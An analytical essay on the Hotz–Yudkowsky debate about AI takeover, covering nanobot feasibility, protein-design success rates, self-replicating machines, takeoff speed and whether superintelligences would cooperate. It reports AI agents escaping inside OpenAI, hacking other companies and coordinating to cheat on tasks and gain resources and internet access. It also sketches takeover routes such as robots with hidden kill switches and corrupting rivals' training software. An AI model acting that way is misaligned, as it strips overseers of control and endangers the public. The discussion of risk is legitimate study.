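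Even if P and NP differ, this may not matter much for nanobots. The difference concerns the worst cases of a problem, and a designer can choose an easier case. One of titotal's readers gave the example of protein folding, which involves working out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. The general mathematical form of this problem is as hard as the hardest problems in NP, yet AI now predicts the shapes of many natural proteins well.

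In his post about the debate, Hotz also discussed formal languages such as Lean and Coq, in which a computer can check a proof that a program behaves as its author intended. Yudkowsky expected advanced AIs to use them. Hotz replied that people avoid these languages because programs are harder to find in them, and that this has nothing to do with human limitations. He also expected AIs to keep writing bugs, because anyone who writes none is working too slowly to compete.

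Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs. Verifying a single operating-system kernel, seL4, once took people 20 person-years. Hotz may still be right that the search is harder in formal languages, but it was not too hard for a 2026 model. The results don't contradict his prediction about bugs, because each proof covers only certain properties, in some cases only for inputs up to a set size. Software is also an unusually favourable case, because Claude can use a proof checker to find out immediately and with certainty whether an attempt has succeeded, and no such checker exists for a molecular machine that nobody has built.

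### AlphaFold and the value of experiment

The two men came close to this issue in the debate when they discussed AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts how proteins fold. Hotz pointed out that it had learned from existing data rather than working out folding from the laws of physics. Yudkowsky answered that it had needed no new experiments. Both were right, since scientists had spent decades measuring the shapes of well over a hundred thousand proteins, and AlphaFold extracted far more from those measurements than people had.

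So it matters whether a similar stock of data exists for the machines in Yudkowsky's scenario. It does for the protein half, but there is hardly any for the diamond half. The success rates that Cowie and colleagues reported come from 351 attempts to place a pair of carbon atoms. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says that training an AI through a million failed attempts to build nanotechnology would be too expensive. He concludes that an AI able to build it must apply what it learned elsewhere to a very unfamiliar problem. That may be possible, but AlphaFold is poor evidence for it, because the proteins it was tested on had much in common with those it had learned from.

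Recent work on protein design allows a rough estimate of the odds of one-shot success. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reports that general-purpose models designed small proteins to bind to five chosen targets. A partner laboratory made 322 of them, and 35, or about 11 percent, bound to their targets. If each design has an independent 11 percent chance of working, a laboratory that tests 20 designs has a 90 percent chance of finding at least one that works. But a machine that needs five such parts to work at once, none of them tested beforehand, would succeed only about once in 60,000 tries.

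Other systems have done better. In August 2026 Anthropic described how two Claude models used open-source software to run protein-design projects of one to two days each, making every design decision without human help. Two outside laboratories tested the designs. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, 354 of 1,320 designs bound, and the rate rose to 35 percent when the stronger model worked on one target at a time. *Latent-X* (Latent Labs Team, 2025) had already reported success rates above 90 percent from a specialist model, though for small ring-shaped molecules called macrocyclic peptides.

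| Designer and task | Designs that bound | Chance that five parts all work first time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 models, small proteins | 11% | about 1 in 60,000 |
| Claude with specialist software, all designs | 27% | about 1 in 720 |
| Claude, best method | 35% | about 1 in 190 |
| Specialist model, ring-shaped peptides | over 90% | better than 1 in 2 |

One-shot success therefore depends heavily on the designer's skill, and a problem that looks hopeless at an 11 percent success rate looks easy at 90 percent. This counts against Hotz's confidence that one-shot success will stay out of reach. But the calculation treats every part as equally difficult, and some are much harder than others. Of OpenAI's 35 successes, 18 were for one target and one was for another. Claude produced 90 designs for a protein with an unusually smooth surface, and the laboratories could not confirm that any of them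 bound. If one of a machine's five parts is that hard, the machine will probably fail on the first try even if the other four parts work.

Binding is also a modest achievement. A protein that sticks to its target may also stick to many other things, fall apart in a day, or have no useful effect. OpenAI's team also used specialist structure-prediction tools to choose which candidates to test. Binding is only a first step toward the proteins Yudkowsky's first factory would need, which would have to fit together, move and carry out chemistry that no living thing performs.

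The odds are much better if the AI can test its parts one at a time. If it tries 20 designs for each of the five parts, or 100 in all, it has a 59 percent chance of finding a working version of every part. OpenAI's test alone used more than 300 designs. So Hotz is right that experiment is very valuable, but an AI that can order a few rounds of it doesn't need to get everything right the first time.

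It is less clear how long those rounds would take. titotal expected people to remain the bottleneck, because somebody has to order the parts, prepare the samples and trace any contamination. Some laboratories are now trying to remove that bottleneck. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes an automated laboratory, built with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, in which the model proposed experiments and used the results to choose the next ones. This cut the cost of producing a protein by 40 percent. Automation can shorten the wait between experiments but not the chemical reactions themselves, and nobody has a comparable laboratory for building with diamond.

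### Machines that copy themselves

Hotz's other argument is about reproduction. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he described two "stacks" of life, one biological and one silicon. The biological stack began with molecules that could copy themselves, and everything since has kept that ability. A bird can survive and breed without civilisation's help, but a robot needs microchips from a fabrication plant, or fab, which is one of the most complicated kinds of factory ever built.

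Fridman suggested a 3D printer that could print another 3D printer. Hotz was interested in building one, but asked how it would etch silicon or dope it (add the traces of other elements that make a chip work). He thought a machine able to reproduce itself today, chips included, would have to contain "most of society". He wasn't even sure our civilisation could copy itself on Mars. He therefore predicted that we will build superintelligence long before we build machines robust enough to survive without us.

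This is a better argument than the one about AES, because an AI running on chips would need spare parts and electricity, and would soon run out of both if it killed everyone tomorrow. Unless it were indifferent to its own future, it would have a strong reason to wait.

Yudkowsky answered in the debate that self-replication is clearly possible because bacteria already do it, and that a superintelligence would not stick to silicon. Hotz was surprised and objected that this was not the usual story. But the usual story, as told in *AGI Ruin*, does start with proteins, because biology already provides a way to replicate.

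Bacteria prove that a microscopic machine can copy itself, and some do it in about twenty minutes. But inventing a design is very different from copying it, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years or more and a vast number of experiments to produce the first bacteria. Intelligent designers should be much faster than evolution, as they were with flight, but we can't tell from bacteria whether a superintelligence would need a week or thirty years to invent a new kind of replicator.

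Copying bacteria more closely would make the design easier but the result less useful. Bacteria don't run neural networks, and if Smalley was right about water-based chemistry, machines made of protein could not produce silicon chips. An AI that had mastered only the first half of Yudkowsky's plan would still depend on human fabs for its hardware. To escape this, it would need the second half, the step to diamond or some other new material, for which the evidence is weakest.

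A new replicator would also have to outgrow existing life. *Grey goo is unlikely* argues against microscopic machines that are better than living cells because they work in a fundamentally different way. It points out that a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria, and that a shortage of materials would likewise limit any nanobot in the wild made largely of something rare. Yudkowsky's machines would avoid this by using only carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen from the air. But known life also needs phosphorus and small amounts of metals, so a machine that did without them would be even less like the bacteria that are supposed to prove it possible.

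Machines could also reproduce more slowly, without new chemistry, if robots gradually took over the mines, power stations and fabs that people run now. Hotz's remark that a self-copying machine would have to contain most of society describes this route quite well. It would take many years of construction in full view, and for much of that time people would probably do the building themselves because it was profitable.

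## Would a slow takeoff make superintelligence safe?

Suppose Hotz is right about chips, factories and nanobots, so that superintelligence takes thirty years to arrive and then has to work with ordinary robots. Yudkowsky would still expect it to kill everyone. His main reply in the debate was that doom requires only a large enough gap in ability between machines and people, and that it hardly matters whether the gap opens over a weekend or over decades.

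### A wide enough gap

Near the start, Yudkowsky asked Hotz how large an intelligence gap he would consider fatal. Hotz asked about dates instead. He later agreed that humanity would be in trouble against minds billions of times smarter than itself, but he didn't say how much smaller a gap would still be dangerous.

Neither FOOM nor nanobots is a crux for Yudkowsky, meaning that being wrong about either would not change his conclusion. He expected a superintelligence to use nanotechnology, but said anyone who doubted this could leave it out. He had also stopped talking about AIs that rewrite their own code, because people found the idea hard to believe and his argument didn't need it. He never accepted Hotz's claim that they agreed about FOOM. *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky* argues that they passed over a real disagreement too quickly. As a result, viewers never heard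 Yudkowsky properly defend the idea Hotz had come to attack.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, restated the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title gives a condition and an outcome, but no date or speed. Yudkowsky thinks the outcome of superintelligence is predictable even though the path to it is not, just as one can predict that an ice cube in hot water will melt but not how it will crack.

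### What the extra time is for

Hotz thought speed mattered because time would let people solve alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match what its makers intend. He also thought that with a date, governments would know when to shut things down, and that politicians would be right to ask whether superintelligence was one, ten or a thousand years away.

Yudkowsky laughed at the first idea. He said he had seen the people working on alignment, and they were not going to solve it in the time available. He replied to the second that nobody will know exactly when superintelligence is about to arrive, because the date is much harder to predict than the endpoint.

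Yudkowsky is probably right about prediction, and Hotz did tend to treat an unknown date as a distant one. But a government can't do much with a prediction of "eventually". Yudkowsky wanted international control of AI chips, which both men agreed sounded terrifying. Living under that for five years would be very different from living under it for a century. People on Yudkowsky's side also estimate dates when they have to. In *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, Gioino (2026) reports that Soares thinks it more likely than not that humanity doesn't have ten years left. So speed matters for deciding what to do about superintelligence, even though it may not affect whether superintelligence kills us.

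The prospect of a slow takeoff is less reassuring if a fast one is also fairly likely. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent. Erdil is a gradualist by the standards of 2026, with a median date of 2040 for full automation, but he and Kokotajlo agreed that either probability was high enough to require a serious plan.

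Time also helps if early failures are visible. In *Thoughts on the Eliezer vs. Hotz AI Safety Debate* (2023), the writer Daniel Miessler reduced Hotz's case to the claim that "we'll have time to adjust". He thought this was a bad bet because the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had taken only a few years. But he saw one reason for hope, which is that almost nothing works well the first time. He imagined someone telling an AI agent to kill an activist, the agent renting a swarm of drones to do it in Trafalgar Square, and lawmakers passing new laws by Monday.

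A milder incident occurred in 2026, and the response was slower. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a post published on the book's first anniversary, describes how AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, got onto the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of July, and in August the public learned that things had been much worse. The early warning Miessler hoped for did come, but the people who had it kept it largely to themselves for two months or more.

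### Does intelligence bring power?

Hotz also doubted that being smarter would let a machine dominate. He argued that companies and governments are already superintelligences, because they do things no individual could, and that a person with a computer is far more capable than a person without one. Yudkowsky disagreed about companies, since an outsider can often point out their mistakes.

Hotz and Yudkowsky argued about this using chess as an example. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played a single game over the internet against tens of thousands of people who voted on each move, and won. Hotz thought that with more practice the crowd would have beaten him easily. Yudkowsky answered that no group of humans, however much it practised, could beat Stockfish 15, a leading chess program. When Hotz said that human brains together have far more computing power than all the machines,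 Yudkowsky agreed, but said that people are very bad at combining them.

He then compared people to planets. He said some AIs would be moons that help us, but others would be suns, and no number of planets and moons outweighs a sun. The real Sun has about 700 times the mass of all its planets combined. The analogy takes for granted how large the gap between the strongest AIs and everyone else will be.

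Chess also differs from life in that both sides start with the same pieces. Stockfish would lose to a grandmaster if it had to play without its queen, and humanity starts with the power stations, the chip factories and the armies. This is the best argument for Hotz's view that intelligence alone doesn't win, but it doesn't make a slow takeoff safe. If machines take over the world's work gradually, as he expects, people will hand over control of these advantages one at a time, because each handover benefits them. A sudden superintelligence might have nothing to work with, whereas one that arrives after thirty years of automation could find most of what it needs already under machine control.

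We also can't assume that people using computers will keep up with computers working alone. For some years after chess programs overtook the best human players, a person working with a program could beat the program alone, but that advantage has almost disappeared.

Hotz also appealed to history, saying that Covid did not kill everyone and that humanity has survived worse. Yudkowsky agreed that killing everyone with a disease would be difficult, but asked whether humanity had ever fought off an alien invasion. Hotz protested that this was unfair. But the question was reasonable, because a virus mutates blindly and can't find out where the vaccine factories are, so surviving pandemics doesn't show that we could survive an intelligent attacker.

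Hotz told Leahy that people kept thwarting his search for power. Leahy said he expected someone a hundred times smarter to succeed, and Hotz replied that this would be true only if nobody else was that smart. Hotz said that an AI that smart, built today, would take over all of Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, but that the attack would fail if Azure had an equally powerful AI that had formally verified Azure's security.

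Hotz makes a large concession by now accepting that intelligence brings power when the gap is wide. He relies on other machines to keep the gap narrow. The link between intelligence and power would be hard for him to deny, because he had used the chicken farm to make the same point to Leahy. He added a "cow man", who rules animals much larger than himself, to show that the farmer's power doesn't come from size.

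The example also undercuts Hotz's idea that rival AIs will protect us. Many chicken farmers compete fiercely with one another, but this hasn't helped the chickens. Leahy pointed out that the farmer keeps chickens only for their meat and might stop if he found a better source. Horses, he said, did not do well once people stopped using them for transport.

Finally, Hotz argued that an AI seeking matter and energy would go for easier targets first, such as Jupiter. Yudkowsky thought humans would be the first target, because they could build a rival superintelligence. Patel, the moderator, asked what would happen once the AIs had used up everything else. Hotz said this was a problem for future generations, and Yudkowsky replied that exponential growth doesn't work like that.

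A rough calculation supports him. Everything people have built weighs about 1.1 × 10^15 kilograms and Jupiter weighs about 1.9 × 10^27, so it would take about 41 doublings to get from one to the other. Hotz said he would welcome an economy that doubles every two years. If its use of materials grew as fast as its output, those doublings would take just over 80 years. Physical limits, such as the need to get rid of waste heat, would make it slower. But Hotz can't assume both that the economy will double every two years and that the danger is comfortably far off.

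### Would superintelligences fight one another?

By the end of the debate, Hotz was relying mostly on the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both defect and get 1 point each instead of 3. Hotz expects superintelligences to be stuck in this position forever.

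Hotz knew of a result that seems to contradict him. Researchers at MIRI had studied "modal agents", programs that can read each other's source code and prove theorems about it. One such program cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Nobody can exploit it, because there is no valid proof that a defector will cooperate. Two copies of the program cooperate with each other because of a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955. By this theorem, a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Here, the statement is that both programs will cooperate. If it is provable, both programs will find the proof and cooperate, which makes it true. The programs can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem they can prove that they will both cooperate, and therefore they do.

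Hotz objected on his blog that this doesn't work for programs in general, and that practical AIs could never prove such things about each other. He added that source code is the last thing he would show to somebody he was negotiating with. Some of Yudkowsky's readers replied that each AI could keep its own workings secret and write a small, readable program to negotiate for it. But then each AI would have to trust the other to honour the deal. Tamper-proof hardware might solve that, if the AIs could agree on who should build it. Hotz became famous by breaking into supposedly secure hardware, so he has good reason to be sceptical.

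So he may well be right about a single round between strangers. But AIs that share a planet would meet repeatedly. Suppose one player cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. With the points above, the other player does at least as well by cooperating if the chance of another round is at least one half. This doesn't hold if a betrayal destroys the victim, because nobody is left to retaliate, and fear of such a betrayal could keep AIs hostile to each other.

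Hotz also allows for enough cooperation to undermine his argument. He told Leahy that people can coordinate not to destroy the world within Dunbar's number, the roughly 150 relationships one person can maintain. There may be far fewer leading superintelligences than that. In his debate with Yudkowsky, he described factions of AIs joining forces to defeat a rival and dividing up what it owned. One such faction would be enough to destroy humanity, which would be the weakest rival and have the most to take.

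The AI agents that broke loose at OpenAI are some evidence that AIs can cooperate, even though Hotz expected such inscrutable weight matrices to betray one another. Yudkowsky and colleagues say that swarms of these agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and to gain resources and internet access, and that they debated, chose leaders and sometimes sacrificed themselves. However, agents from one company are probably very alike, and AIs with different designs and goals should find it harder to cooperate.

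If the machines did fight, it isn't clear why people would benefit. *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky* points out that AIs that can't cooperate need not be friendly to humans. Yudkowsky compared schemes for playing superintelligences off against each other to designs for perpetual motion machines, which grow more complicated until the inventor can no longer see the flaw. None of the AIs wants people to flourish, so he sees no reason why any arrangement of them would lead to that.

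Hotz answers that some superintelligent AIs will be on our side. He told Leahy that the best defence against a manipulative AI would be an AI of his own, in his room and on his team. But if one superintelligence can't tell whether another plans to betray it, Hotz is even less likely to be able to tell whether his own AI plans to betray him.

His balance of power also needs the AIs to be independent of each other. *On George Hotz's doomcorp idea* paraphrases his challenge to explain how a company with excellent AI could end the world within twenty years if that were its aim. The post suggests selling military robots with a hidden switch that makes them attack everybody, and expects Hotz to reply that robots from other suppliers would fight them off. It answers that the company's AI could secretly corrupt the operating systems on which competitors train their AIs, so that those AIs also served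 the company. That would be a very ambitious attack, and the rival AIs might well detect it, but having many AIs is less reassuring if they all run on the same software.

### Breaking one link

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who took notes on the debate, thought Hotz treated Yudkowsky's story as a series of steps and believed that refuting any one of them would show we were safe. Yudkowsky's conclusion did not depend on most of the steps Hotz attacked. For example, if nanobots are impossible, a superintelligence could use robots, hackers or hired people instead.

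One reader replied that the extreme scenario does require all of its conditions, namely an AI with goals, goals that stay stable, rapid self-improvement and the means to kill, so refuting any one of them refutes the scenario. AI might still cause serious but containable harm.

The two views are more compatible than they seem. If doom requires four steps, each 80 percent likely, its probability is 41 percent, and refuting one step brings it to zero. If there are three independent routes to doom, each 20 percent likely, the total is 49 percent, and ruling one out only lowers it to 36 percent. Mowshowitz is right that ruling out a route does not make us safe. But someone has to justify the 20 percent for each remaining route, and saying that a superintelligence would think of something isn't enough. We can predict that Stockfish will win without knowing its moves because it has beaten people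 so many times. No superintelligence has ever competed against humanity, so there is much less evidence for predicting that it would win.

Hotz would do better to attack the two things all the routes share, an AI's dangerous goals and its large lead over people. But he accepts that a brilliant machine need not be kind, and he expects machines to far surpass us eventually. He can then only argue from the balance of power between machines, and his case for that is weak.

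### A gradualist's warning

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who had long argued that takeoff would be gradual, gave three lectures in Toronto and opened the first by saying he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that he defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals of their own and running the world as humans do now, with anyone who tried to stop them as ineffective as one person trying to stop the American military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition doesn't require it, so Hotz's point that humanity is hard to exterminate doesn't rebut his argument. Christiano puts the risk over three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

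Christiano now also takes seriously the kind of rapid explosion that Hotz argued against in the 2023 debate. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave roughly a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, and his main short-term fear was that AI would automate its own development. His numbers are one expert's judgment, but he had long argued for the slower view. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) remarks that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing.

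Christiano also told Patel that no single current approach to alignment has better than even odds of letting us control a superintelligence, and that the hope is for AIs to find the solution during the intelligence explosion itself. He wants the laboratories to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models from theft, because once someone has stolen a superintelligence, its makers can no longer slow down safely. Hotz wanted to know the date before anyone shut anything down. Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, said it was urgent to find out whether AI that could overthrow the government was three, six or twelve months away.
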